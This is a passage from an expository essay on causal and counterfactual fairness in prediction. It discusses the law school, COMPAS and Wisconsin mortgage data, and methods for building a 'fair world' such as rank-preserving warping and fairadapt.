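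Silva's counterexample is correct, but Rosenblatt and Witter are open about choosing the causal model themselves. They contrast their theorem with earlier work in which the model comes first and demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. Their theorem therefore shows what happens when the model doesn't have to describe anything. That is a useful warning to a regulator who lets a company supply its own causal model, but a school can't use it to learn what a real student's prediction would be if her race were different.

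They also reran the law school study, comparing four groups defined by race and sex. The Level 2 predictions did not differ significantly between the groups, but the Level 3 predictions did (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵), as did the error terms they are based on. This can happen because a regression on race and sex makes the errors average zero for each race and for each sex, but not for every combination of the two.

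The rerun is good evidence against the Level 3 model, which assumes that the errors are independent of race and sex. Kusner and colleagues had pointed out that data can refute this kind of assumption, which implies demographic parity. The rerun is weaker evidence about the definition of counterfactual fairness, since a predictor built on a wrong model may not be counterfactually fair. It also makes Fair Add's lower prediction error less impressive, because some of the accuracy may have come from group differences that remained in the error terms.

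Two simple methods that adjust scores within each group also did well in the rerun, with errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Level 2. Both methods preserve the original order within each group. Rosenblatt and Witter think a fair algorithm should do this, since someone who did better under unfair conditions should also do better in a world without them. This argument concerns an ideal world and holds only if the unfair conditions harmed everyone in the group in similar ways. If one student's school was far worse than another's, a fair world might well reverse their order.

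In some settings, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group measure. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider cases where race has no effect on the true outcome but the two are associated in the data. If race affects which crimes the police record, but not who commits them, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. If selection into the dataset depends on race and the outcome, it is equivalent to equalized odds. If selection depends on race and other features, it is equivalent to predictive parity. In the model of *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), counterfactual fairness requires equal distributions only among people who share the value of a further variable. An analyst therefore needs a causal graph to know which group measure to use, if any.

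### Equations that no data can tell apart

The correlation ρ raises the same problem as the two savings models. No experiment could tell those models apart because they disagreed only about how much a particular person would have saved in the other group.

Loftus and colleagues give a general way to construct such rivals from percentiles. Each person has a number U between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the first equation gives them the score at that percentile of their group's distribution. This reproduces the score distributions of both groups exactly. A second equation reverses the percentiles in group 1 only, so that a person with U = 0.9 gets the score at the 10th percentile. The distribution in group 1 stays the same, since every percentile still has someone in it. But a student at the 90th percentile of group 0 would have been at the 90th percentile of group 1 under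 the first equation and at the 10th under the second.

In Silva's normal example, the two equations correspond to a ρ of 1 and a ρ of −1.

Background knowledge helps rule out the second equation, which hardly anyone would believe, but choosing between 1 and 0.6 is much harder. Silva compares X = A + ε, where a person has the same error term in every group, with X = A + ε_A, where the error may differ between groups. The law school's Level 3 model takes the first form, so it assumes that a student whose LSAT score is five points above the model's prediction for her race and sex would also have scored five points above its prediction if she had been of another race. If part of the five points was luck on the day of the exam, there is no strong reason to think she would have had the same luck if her race had been different.

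The school could avoid the problem by requiring only that race have no effect on predictions on average. Kusner and colleagues reject this because, as in the Berkeley departments, the average effect can be zero even when some people lose and others gain. Silva recommends reporting the range of answers that fit the data, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* tries to do. A wide range would disappoint a school that wants a certificate of fairness, but it would be less misleading than a single figure that depends on an unstated ρ.

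### Keeping the laws and changing the past

All of these counterfactuals change a person's attribute without specifying how the person came to have the new value. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for Bob, an imaginary Black defendant, to have been White. His parents might have been White, or the difference might go further back, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood.

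Backtracking counterfactuals require answers to questions like these. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers keep every equation unchanged and vary the background factors until the equations produce the hypothetical fact. They suggest fairness as a future application because people dispute whether intervening on race or gender makes sense.

The loan applicant in the earlier calculation has A = 1, U = 10, savings of 6 and a score of 9. If a relative's gift raised the savings to 10, the score would be 17. Under backtracking, the gift isn't possible, because savings have to come from the equation X = U − 4A. Savings of 10 would instead require a different U or a different group. If the applicant had a U of 14, perhaps through higher earnings, the score would again be 17. If the applicant belonged to group 0 with the same U of 10, it would be 20.

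To choose between these histories, the analyst needs a measure of how close each one is to what happened. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show in a similar example that the answer depends on the measure. Some hypotheticals have no answer, because no values of the background factors could produce them under the existing equations.

None of this describes a world without discrimination, because both penalties stay in the equations. Backtracking seems more useful for finding what led to a refusal than for deciding what a fair prediction would be.

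de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, let the analyst list the background factors that may change and hold the others at their real values. If the applicant's group has to stay the same, the score is 17, and if U has to stay the same, it is 20. The bank's records can't settle which of them to hold fixed.

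## Criminal risk scores: two ways to construct a fair world

A counterfactually fair prediction of a student's grades is still based on a model of a world in which race and sex affect grades. A court could instead ask for the risk a defendant would pose in a world without racial discrimination. Two groups of researchers have developed ways to calculate this. Each starts with a model of the observed world, turns it into a model of a fairer one, and tests the result on the same criminal records from Florida. They disagree about how much of race's influence to remove and how to score a defendant whose record comes from the real world.

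### The COMPAS data

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. US courts have used it to help decide whether to hold defendants in jail before trial. It scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on factors such as criminal history, family history and social status.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on more than 11,000 people given risk scores in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The data include each person's age, sex, race and prior convictions, and whether they reoffended within two years. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to be classed as higher risk. Critics replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity, as Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) recount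 in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. Both sides could be right, since equalized odds and predictive parity rarely hold at the same time.

"Reoffended" here means only that the police arrested the person again, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) stress in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. Both methods predict this recorded outcome, and for now we can too. The task is to estimate the probability that a new defendant will reoffend within two years.

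### The nearest fair distribution

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) ask the analyst to draw a causal graph and mark which paths from race to the outcome are unfair. In their COMPAS graph, race affects reoffending both directly and through prior convictions. They mark only the direct path as unfair, assuming for illustration that a court may use prior convictions even if race has influenced them.

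Let p be the distribution that the observed data come from. It gives the probability of every combination of race, age, sex, record and outcome. Nabi and Shpitser choose the distribution nearest to p among those in which the unfair effect is zero or close to zero. They call it p* and describe it as a hypothetical "fair world".

They measure nearness by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log [p(z) / q(z)],

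where the sum runs over all combinations z. The divergence is zero if q is the same as p, and it grows as q gives less probability to things that often happen under p. With a finite set of records, minimising it amounts to looking for the fair model that makes those records most probable.

Suppose that among defendants of the same age and sex and with the same record, police rearrest 24% of a disadvantaged group and 15% of everyone else. In a world without this direct effect of group membership, both groups have the same rate. If the groups are equal in size, the nearest such world has a rate of 19.5% and a divergence of 0.0065 from the observed world. A world with a rate of 15% for everyone is about twice as far away, at 0.0139.

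In the basketball league, someone had to choose the level at which to make the groups equal. Here, minimizing the divergence sets that level, but the result depends on the groups' relative sizes. If three-quarters of the defendants belonged to the disadvantaged group, the nearest fair rate would be 21.75%. It is hard to see why risk in a fair world should depend on who is in the county's courts. The divergence measures how easily one could distinguish two worlds from data, which may have little to do with how much of society would have to change.

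### New defendants come from the real world

A new defendant comes from the observed distribution p, not the fair distribution p*. If prior convictions are distributed differently in p*, entering the defendant's real convictions into the fair model would mix the two distributions, and the model would no longer be guaranteed to remove the unfair effect.

Nabi and Shpitser's remedy uses only the variables, written W, whose distribution is the same in both worlds. The prediction is E*[Y | W], the average outcome in the fair world for people with the same W. The method averages over everything else about the defendant, using the values that such people would have in the fair world. They do this because they see no unique way to determine which values the fair version of a particular person would have.

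This can throw away a lot of information. If W contains only age and sex, a man with 23 prior convictions gets the same score as a man of the same age with none. Nabi and Shpitser accept that the method ignores known facts, and say this is unavoidable if making the best use of those facts would be discriminatory. The analyst has some control over the loss. Changing more parts of the model brings p* closer to p, but also leaves fewer variables in W.

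Removing the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status lowered accuracy on the Adult income data from 82% to 72%. In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser reduce this loss of accuracy by fitting the model to the old and new cases together and treating the new outcomes as missing data. In one simulation, the average squared error was 3.5 for the original method, 1.2 for the new one and 1.0 for a model without a fairness constraint. All three figures measure error against outcomes from the unfair world.

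In their COMPAS experiment, Nabi and Shpitser applied the constraint to the model of reoffending. Without it, being Black instead of White multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 through the direct path. The odds are the probability of reoffending divided by the probability of not reoffending. They required this multiplier to lie between 0.95 and 1.05. With this constraint, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas leaving race out of the model reduced it to 64.0%.

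The constrained model still uses race, which may be why it did better than the model without it. The constraint limits only the average direct effect, which can hide opposite effects on different people, as it did at Berkeley.

They also estimated the direct effect of race in Northpointe's own scores, got an odds ratio of 2.1, and called the tool "severely discriminatory". They didn't have Northpointe's formula or all of its inputs, so they approximated the formula from age, sex and prior convictions, leaving out race because Northpointe does too. But in this graph, a direct effect is any effect that doesn't go through prior convictions. If race affects a defendant's family history or social status, and these raise the score, that effect counts as direct. The odds ratio may therefore reflect other paths that the graph leaves out, and someone would have to judge whether those paths are fair.

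Nabi and Shpitser insist on an accurate model of the observed world. An unobserved common cause can make it impossible to determine the size of an unfair effect from the data. An earlier method by Zhang, Wu and Wu dealt with this by cutting paths out of the graph until the calculation became possible. Nabi and Shpitser call that "redefining success", because repairing a false model may not make the real world any fairer. They suggest measuring the missing cause or calculating bounds on the effect instead.

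### Removing every effect of race

Bothmann and colleagues start from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Someone has to decide what makes people equal for a given purpose, and a court might use their probability of reoffending. If race is a protected attribute, two defendants count as equals when they would have the same probability of reoffending in the fictitious, normatively desired world, where race has no effect on the outcome.

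Bothmann and colleagues' COMPAS graph has arrows from race to prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and reoffending. The fair world has none of these arrows, so the researchers must estimate what each defendant's record would be without them. They pick a single value for each person, whereas Nabi and Shpitser average over the possible values.

They do this by *rank preservation*, which Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) set out in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*. In an example with invented numbers, a 40-year-old non-White man has 8 prior offences.

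1. Fit one model that predicts prior offences from age and sex among non-White defendants, and another among White defendants. For a man of 40, the first model predicts 5 and the second predicts 3.
2. Subtract the prediction for his own group from his actual record. He has 3 more priors than predicted.
3. Find the rank of this difference within his group. Suppose it is larger than 80% of the differences among non-White defendants.
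4. Find the difference at the same rank among White defendants. Suppose it is 2.
5. Add this to the White model's prediction. His adjusted record is 3 + 2 = 5 priors.

The analyst then adjusts the seriousness of the charge in the same way, and uses the adjusted record and charge to adjust the outcome. She leaves White defendants' data unchanged. She then trains an ordinary prediction model on the adjusted dataset. For a new non-White defendant, she adjusts his record and charge before entering them into the model.

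An attribute change that preserved ranks would also give this man 5 priors. But for a White man of 40 with 5 priors, an attribute change would raise his record to 8, while the rank-preserving method leaves it at 5. Bothmann and colleagues also consider it an advantage that they don't have to say what changing someone's race would mean. They still rely on modularity, an assumption that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

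Bothmann and colleagues accept that using non-White defendants as the standard, or something in between, would be equally valid. In the example with rates of 24% and 15%, their method gives both groups the rate of whichever group is the standard. A court that jails people above a fixed level of risk would jail very different numbers of people depending on which standard was used.

### What happened to the scores

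In their COMPAS experiment, Bothmann and colleagues built the models on 80% of the data and compared real-world and fair-world predictions for the rest.

| | Non-White defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in predicted risk | −9.2 points | −0.5 points |
| Share whose prediction fell | 76% | 41% |
| Share whose prediction rose | 24% | 59% |

The average change for White defendants was small enough to be due to chance. The largest fall in predicted risk among non-White defendants was from 0.83 to 0.30, for a 63-year-old man whose 23 priors became 15.

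The smaller record explains less than half of this fall. In the real-world model, each prior offence adds 0.15 to the log-odds of reoffending, so removing 8 priors would lower his risk from 0.83 to about 0.60. The remaining 30 percentage points come from the new model, in which each prior adds only 0.05.

*Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, makes this kind of split systematically. It subtracts a person's fair-world prediction from their real-world prediction, then divides the difference into the effect of adjusting each feature and a remainder due to training the model on different data.

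The flatter relationship between record and risk also changes the scores of people whose data nobody adjusted. The score of a 50-year-old White woman with 30 priors fell from 0.94 to 0.53, while that of a 54-year-old non-White man with no priors rose from 0.15 to 0.22.

The woman's score is puzzling, because White defendants have the same records and outcomes in both worlds. Perhaps priors were always less predictive for White defendants, and the real-world model overestimated her risk by pooling the groups. Or perhaps the adjustment weakened the relationship between record and outcome, and the new score underestimates her risk. An analyst could check by fitting a model to White defendants alone and seeing whether the weight on priors is closer to 0.15 or 0.05.

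Bothmann and colleagues call the experiment illustrative and warn against treating it as a full application. They say the true graph will be more complex and that domain experts should help draw it. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the method behaves than of how much discrimination exists in Broward County.

### Which paths may stay?

The predicted risk for the man with 23 priors depends heavily on which paths are removed. Nabi and Shpitser allow the path through prior convictions, so he would keep all 23. If we accept their estimate of the direct effect and divide his odds by 1.3, his risk falls only from 0.83 to 0.79. Removing every path lowers it to 0.30. This comparison is rough because the two research teams fitted different models.

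Both sides appeal to the law. Nabi and Shpitser quote *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 employment case in which a US appeals court asked what the employer would have done if the employee had been of another race "and everything else had been the same". That question describes a direct effect of race. Bothmann and colleagues argue that if the law requires us to disregard someone's race, we should also disregard the consequences of their race.

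Neither argument works as a general rule. *Carson* concerned one employer's treatment of one worker, so it was natural to ask about the direct effect, but other parts of discrimination law also cover indirect effects. Those parts usually allow a defence, such as business necessity in the United States or a legitimate aim under the EU's Racial Equality Directive. Laws with such a defence permit race to have some consequences if they are justified, so an analyst has to examine the causal paths separately.

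Nabi and Shpitser's method can handle either answer if the size of the chosen effects can be determined from the data. They point out that failing a physical fitness test may be a fair reason to reject someone for a construction job but not for an accounting job. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2019), Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser say that policymakers, legal experts or the general public should help decide which paths are permissible.

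Bothmann's group has since moved closer to this position. In an invented case in *Privilege Scores*, a woman complains that a bank refused her a mortgage because of her gender. The bank can defend the part of the gap that arises through her career path, but an effect of gender outside such "admissible paths" supports her complaint.

### Biased records and real disadvantage

Even if everyone agreed on the paths, an effect of race on the COMPAS outcome could mean that police are more likely to catch members of one group when they offend, or that social disadvantage leads more members of that group to offend. In each of three invented towns, 30% of the advantaged group reoffend and police rearrest half of these, which gives a rearrest rate of 15%. The disadvantaged group's figures vary between towns.

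| Disadvantaged group | Share who reoffend | Share of reoffenders rearrested | Rearrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Town 2 | 48% | 50% | 24% |
| Town 3 | 40% | 60% | 24% |

The records show only the last column. Removing every effect of race, with the advantaged group as the standard, gives the disadvantaged group a risk of 15% in all three towns. In Town 1, this corrects a distortion, because the groups actually reoffend equally often. In Town 2, the recorded gap is real, and the corrected scores hide it. In Town 3, correcting for policing alone would lower the disadvantaged group's rate to 20%, so removing the whole gap goes too far.

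Prior records have the same problem, so the path that Nabi and Shpitser permit can also carry bias. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimates how many crimes a group has committed by dividing its arrests by the share of its crimes that lead to arrest. Suppose two groups have 400 arrests each, but 40% of one group's crimes lead to arrest and only 20% of the other's do. The first group has committed 1,000 crimes and the second 2,000. Matching people by arrests therefore means comparing people with different histories of offending, and may make a biased risk score look fair.

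Leaving a variable out of a model can sometimes improve its predictions of actual offending. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) considers a place where neighbourhood has little influence on crime but a lot on policing. Adding a defendant's neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime, because the model assigns higher risk to people from heavily policed neighbourhoods, who are arrested more often but are little more likely to offend.

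How accurately arrests measure crime depends on the type of offence. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) identifies drug offences as a particular problem, and notes that many risk tools count an arrest for any new crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where the police choose whom to stop.

For violent crime, they found a different pattern in about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within a state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. This was largely because arrests were rarer in places with a larger share of Black offenders. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, and some communities may distrust the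 police too much to help them. The data leave out unreported crimes, but they are a good reason not to assume that every correction should lower Black defendants' scores.

### What should a court use?

A judge who is deciding whether to release someone before trial cares about crimes rather than arrests, so correcting for biased policing serves both fairness and public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use this point to argue that fairness need not make the public less safe. Other researchers, such as Sam Corbett-Davies, hold that meeting common definitions of fairness must in theory reduce safety somewhat. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that predicting rearrest less accurately does not make the public less safe if the rearrest records are biased.

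That reply is good but incomplete. They also say that reliable data on who commits crimes don't exist, which makes it just as hard to show that a fairness correction is harmless as to show that it does harm. In Town 1 the correction does no harm, while in Town 2 it means releasing people who are more dangerous than their scores suggest.

Nabi and colleagues assign a value of 1 to releasing someone who doesn't reoffend, −1 to jailing anyone, and −θ to releasing someone who reoffends. If a defendant's chance of reoffending is r, the average value of release is 1 − r − θr, so release is better than jail when r is below 2/(1 + θ). With θ = 3, release is better when the chance of reoffending is below 50%.

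Suppose a defendant's risk is 60% in the real-world model and 45% in the fair one, and the court would jail him at 60% but release him at 45%. Release is probably right if the 15-point gap comes entirely from biased policing. But if the gap comes entirely from real disadvantage, his chance of reoffending is still 60%, and releasing him is worth −1.4, which is worse than the −1 for jailing him.

When Nabi and colleagues applied this scheme to 5,278 COMPAS defendants, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in jailing at most values of θ. It didn't close the gap, because they still allowed the path through prior convictions. When θ was between 2 and 3, the policies with and without the fairness constraint both jailed fewer people than Nabi and colleagues assumed the courts had, and when θ was above 3, both jailed more.

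Bothmann and colleagues argue that when a defendant's disadvantage is real, society may decide to take responsibility for the way race has affected his chances instead of leaving it with him. Their examples include racial profiling and higher rates of rearrest, which are largely problems of recording, but also education and where people live. The argument is strongest for the last two, since nobody should spend months in jail because their school was bad.

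However, when a released defendant commits another crime, the victim bears the harm. "Society" bears it only if the public helps to share it, for instance by paying for supervision, treatment or compensation. Silva's proposals for sharing the burden of failed loans have the same purpose. Using a fair score does not by itself spread the harm, and the judge can no longer see from the score how much risk the court is accepting.

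A court concerned with safety would do better to use the best available estimate of actual reoffending, corrected for biased policing where there is evidence of it. It could then allow for disadvantage openly, by raising the level of risk at which it jails people or by paying to make release safer. An ideal-world score may be useful for other purposes, such as estimating how much of a group's recorded risk society has created, but it shouldn't replace a forecast of what a person will do after release.

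### Why nobody can check the ranks

The rank-preserving method assumes that someone at the 80th percentile of their group in the real world would also be at the 80th percentile in the fair one. Court records cannot confirm this, because they cover only the real world. The same lack of evidence left ρ undetermined in Silva's two-group example.

A mistake wouldn't show up in the adjusted data either. If a fair world reversed the order of non-White defendants' records, like the reversed percentiles that Loftus and colleagues describe, every comparison between groups would stay the same, but the man with 23 priors would have hardly any. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify effects on individuals, so they call their method "quasi-individual". A simulation can test whether the method recovers a fair world in which ranks stay the same, but not whether ranks would stay the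 same in a real fair world.

Ranks are even harder to interpret for the outcome, since a person either reoffends or doesn't. The method ranks people by the difference between this outcome and their predicted probability of reoffending, so among those who reoffended, someone with a predicted risk of 0.2 ranks above someone with 0.7. It isn't clear what it would mean for the first person to keep that rank in another world.

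Like the law school methods that kept the order within each group, this method works only if discrimination affected everyone in a group similarly, but policing varies from street to street. Suppose two non-White men of the same age each have 10 priors. The first man would have had only 5 if he had lived elsewhere, because police patrolled his street heavily, while the second would have had 10 anywhere. They have the same rank, so the method gives them the same adjusted record. In a fair world their records would differ by 5, and patrol logs could be better evidence of that difference than rank.

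## Mortgage lending: measuring accuracy in a fair world

A model trained on adjusted court records will probably predict real rearrests less accurately than one trained on the original records. It may still be better at predicting what would happen in a fairer world, so its accuracy depends on which world's outcomes we compare its predictions with.

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Charlotte Leininger, Simon Rittel and Ludwig Bothmann argue for using the fair world's outcomes. They say this resolves the familiar conflicts between different group measures of fairness and between fairness and accuracy. Their real-world test uses mortgage applications from Wisconsin.

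### Why group measures conflict

In the Wisconsin data, lenders approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. These percentages are the groups' *base rates*. Suppose a model predicts the lenders' decisions. In each group, it identifies 80% of the approved applicants, and 80% of its predicted approvals are correct.

Lenders approve 679 of every 1,000 White applicants and 486 of every 1,000 Black applicants. The model identifies 80% of these approvals in each group, or 543 and 389 applicants. If 80% of its predicted approvals are also correct in each group, it must wrongly predict approval for 136 of the 321 White applicants whom lenders refuse (42%) and 97 of the 514 Black applicants whom they refuse (19%). Although both 80% rates are the same across groups, the model is more than twice as likely to wrongly predict approval for a refused White applicant as for a refused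 Black applicant.

Alexandra Chouldechova gives the general formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. FNR is the share of positive cases that the model misses, and FPR is the share of negative cases that it predicts as positive. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. Chouldechova uses this to explain the dispute over COMPAS, where the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

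Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions. In each group, 70% of the people with a score of 70% should have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. People who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't have it. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if the data are close to one of these cases. This *impossibility theorem* applies to a judge's estimates as much as to an algorithm's.

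### The cost of a fairness requirement

The second conflict arises when a fairness requirement rules out the most accurate model, so the lender has to use a less accurate one. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, describes this trade-off as the field's prevailing assumption, but notes that some researchers have improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had.

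Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, show how both can happen. In their example, half of each group is qualified. Qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average. Because the gap between averages is smaller in the disadvantaged group, the exam distinguishes qualified from unqualified people less well there.

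The most accurate pass marks are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. At these marks, 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 makes these failure rates equal, but 15.9% of unqualified people in that group then pass, and the group's overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

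If qualified members of the disadvantaged group average 2 on a second exam and unqualified members average 1, using both exams cuts the group's lowest possible error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%. A lender might similarly reduce errors by looking at the rent payments of applicants with short credit histories.

### What changes in a fair world

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann make the whole comparison in Bothmann and colleagues' fictitious, normatively desired world instead of collecting more data about applicants. In that world, race has no effect on the outcome.

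If race also has no common causes with the other variables, applicants' features and outcomes have the same joint distribution in each group. For any model that uses only those features, predictions and outcomes also have the same joint distribution in each group. Every rate calculated from predictions and outcomes is then the same for both groups, so demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all hold, even if the model is inaccurate.

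The impossibility theorem still holds in the fair world, which falls under one of the theorem's exceptions because removing every effect of race gives the groups equal base rates by construction. Leininger and colleagues say so, and add that equal base rates are justified if we presume that the real differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. Their calculation can't support that presumption, so a lender who doubts it has no reason to think the conflict has gone away.

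In the savings example, the recorded score is 2U − 11A, and with both effects removed it is 2U. We can compare the accuracy of two predictions when the groups are the same size. One matches the recorded score exactly, and the other is 2U − 5.5, which satisfies demographic parity.

| Average squared error | Perfect prediction of recorded scores | Prediction with parity |
|---|---|---|
| Against recorded scores | 0 | 30.25 |
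| Against fair-world scores | 60.5 | 30.25 |

Requiring parity makes the predictions worse in the first row and better in the second. *ABCFair* (2024), a comparison of fairness methods, reports the same reversal in real data, using a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness when tested on biased labels. When the same models were tested on the unbiased labels, accuracy rose with fairness, and the methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse.

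In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), Plečko and Bareinboim calculate how much accuracy a model loses when they remove the effect of the protected attribute along each causal path. On several real datasets, they find that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. This result and the apparently opposite one above can both be right, because Plečko and Bareinboim measure the losses against recorded outcomes, and the dispute is about whether those are the outcomes that matter.

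### Are the groups alike underneath?

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on from the measurements used in their place. A lender wants to know how reliably someone would repay a loan, but sees only things like income and debt.

Friedler and colleagues describe two worldviews about how measurements relate to the qualities they are meant to capture. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements closely reflect those qualities. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of those qualities, so any large gap in the measurements comes from the way we measure. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the second view to biased arrest records like those in Town 1.

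Giving groups equal outcomes doesn't discriminate if the groups have the same underlying ability. Friedler and colleagues point out that if one group is better at the task, equal outcomes can be unfair to that group, because some of its members get worse decisions than less able members of the other group. Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that people who seem to disagree about whether to compare individuals or groups often actually disagree about whether one group finds it harder to reach a given score.

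"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups may really differ, but the decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the causes are outside people's control. Friedler and colleagues mention this second interpretation but treat it as mathematically the same as the first. The first interpretation, that the groups don't really differ, is a claim about the observed world, and repayment records could be evidence against it. If it is true, a lender can approve both groups at the same rate without necessarily increasing defaults. The second describes an ideal, and a lender who adopts it should expect more defaults. The fair world that Leininger and colleagues construct looks the same under either interpretation.

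### Two ways to adjust the data

Nobody has records from a fair world, so an analyst has to construct them. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) do this in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*. Their method, fairadapt, works through the causal graph in order and gives everyone the data they would have had as a member of a chosen baseline group.

In one example, a woman has more education than 60% of women. The method first gives her the level of education that exceeds that of 60% of men. It then finds how her salary ranks among women with her original education, and gives her the salary at that rank among men with her new education. It adjusts the outcome last. The method estimates the distributions with random forests, a standard machine learning technique. The analyst can also name resolving variables, which the method does not change.

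Yes-or-no outcomes don't have a natural rank, so fairadapt changes some of them at random. In Wisconsin, lenders refused 51.4% of Black applicants and 32.1% of White applicants. If we ignore the other variables, the method would turn 37.5% of the Black applicants' refusals into approvals. The full method also uses applicants' other features, but the choice between refused applicants with the same features is still random.

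The other method, residual-based warping, is the rank-preserving adjustment that Bothmann's group applied to the COMPAS data. It estimates only an average for each group, given features such as age, which is easier than estimating whole distributions, as fairadapt does.

Bothmann and colleagues compared warping and fairadapt in 1,000 simulations in which they knew the fair world. Both methods nearly eliminated the average gap in predicted risk between men and women, reducing it from 0.112 to within 0.002 of zero. But warping ranked individuals more accurately. Its estimated ranks had a correlation of 0.89 with people's ranks in the true fair world, compared with 0.81 for fairadapt.

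Both methods did worse when the causal graph was wrong. In another set of simulations, gender also affected age, but the analysts' graph left out this effect. The gap started at 0.172, and the methods reduced it only to 0.036 and 0.056.

### The simulation and the Wisconsin study

Leininger and colleagues first ran 25 simulations of credit applications, each with 10,000 people, half of them in the protected group. Each simulation had a real world and a fair one. The researchers applied both methods to the real-world data, then trained and tested a separate model on each of the four versions of the data. They scored fairness as 1 minus the gap between the groups, so 1 means no gap.

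In the real world, the scores were 0.825 for demographic parity and 0.782 for equal false positive rates. In the true fair world, the scores for all four fairness measures were above 0.98, and in the adjusted data they were all above 0.96.

The Wisconsin study used data on 83,808 applications from 2022 that US lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. About 95% of the applicants were White and 5% were Black. The model of lenders' decisions included the loan's size and purpose and the applicant's debt ratio, age and gender. Leininger and colleagues treated every effect of race as unjust, including any effect through debt.

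| | Original data | After fairadapt | After warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.809 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.840 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.823 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Predictive parity | 0.891 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| AUC | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, measures how well a model predicts. Here it is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen approved application higher than a randomly chosen refused one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

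The accuracy figures in the bottom row are not comparable, because each column has a different set of correct answers. The 0.716 measures how well a model predicts what lenders did, while the other two figures measure how well models predict approvals that the adjustment methods partly generated. Bothmann and colleagues warn against ranking such models, since they describe different worlds. The differences of 0.003 and 0.004 therefore don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by making its model almost perfectly fair. To find that out, the lender would have to test all three models on the same outcomes.

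The AUC could hardly have changed much anyway, because the dataset has only about 4,360 Black applicants. Raising their approval rate to the White rate adds about 840 approvals, or 1% of the dataset.

### Does the validation test work?

Leininger and colleagues also propose a test for analysts who can't observe the true fair world. They train eleven models on the original data, penalizing any difference between the groups' average predictions. The penalty rises from zero in the first model to a level in the last that brings the difference below one percentage point. They then test all eleven on the adjusted data. If performance improves as the penalty grows, as it did on the true fair-world data in their simulation, they conclude that the adjustment has approximated the fair world. In Wisconsin, both methods passed, although the improvements were small.

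This can catch an adjustment that leaves most of the gap in place. But an adjustment that makes the groups equal in the wrong way may pass too. Consider three rival fair worlds for the savings example:

- Everyone scores 2U, as members of group 0 do now.
- Everyone scores 2U − 11, as members of the disadvantaged group do now.
- The groups have the same scores as in the first world, but the order within the disadvantaged group is reversed, so its most reliable members come last.

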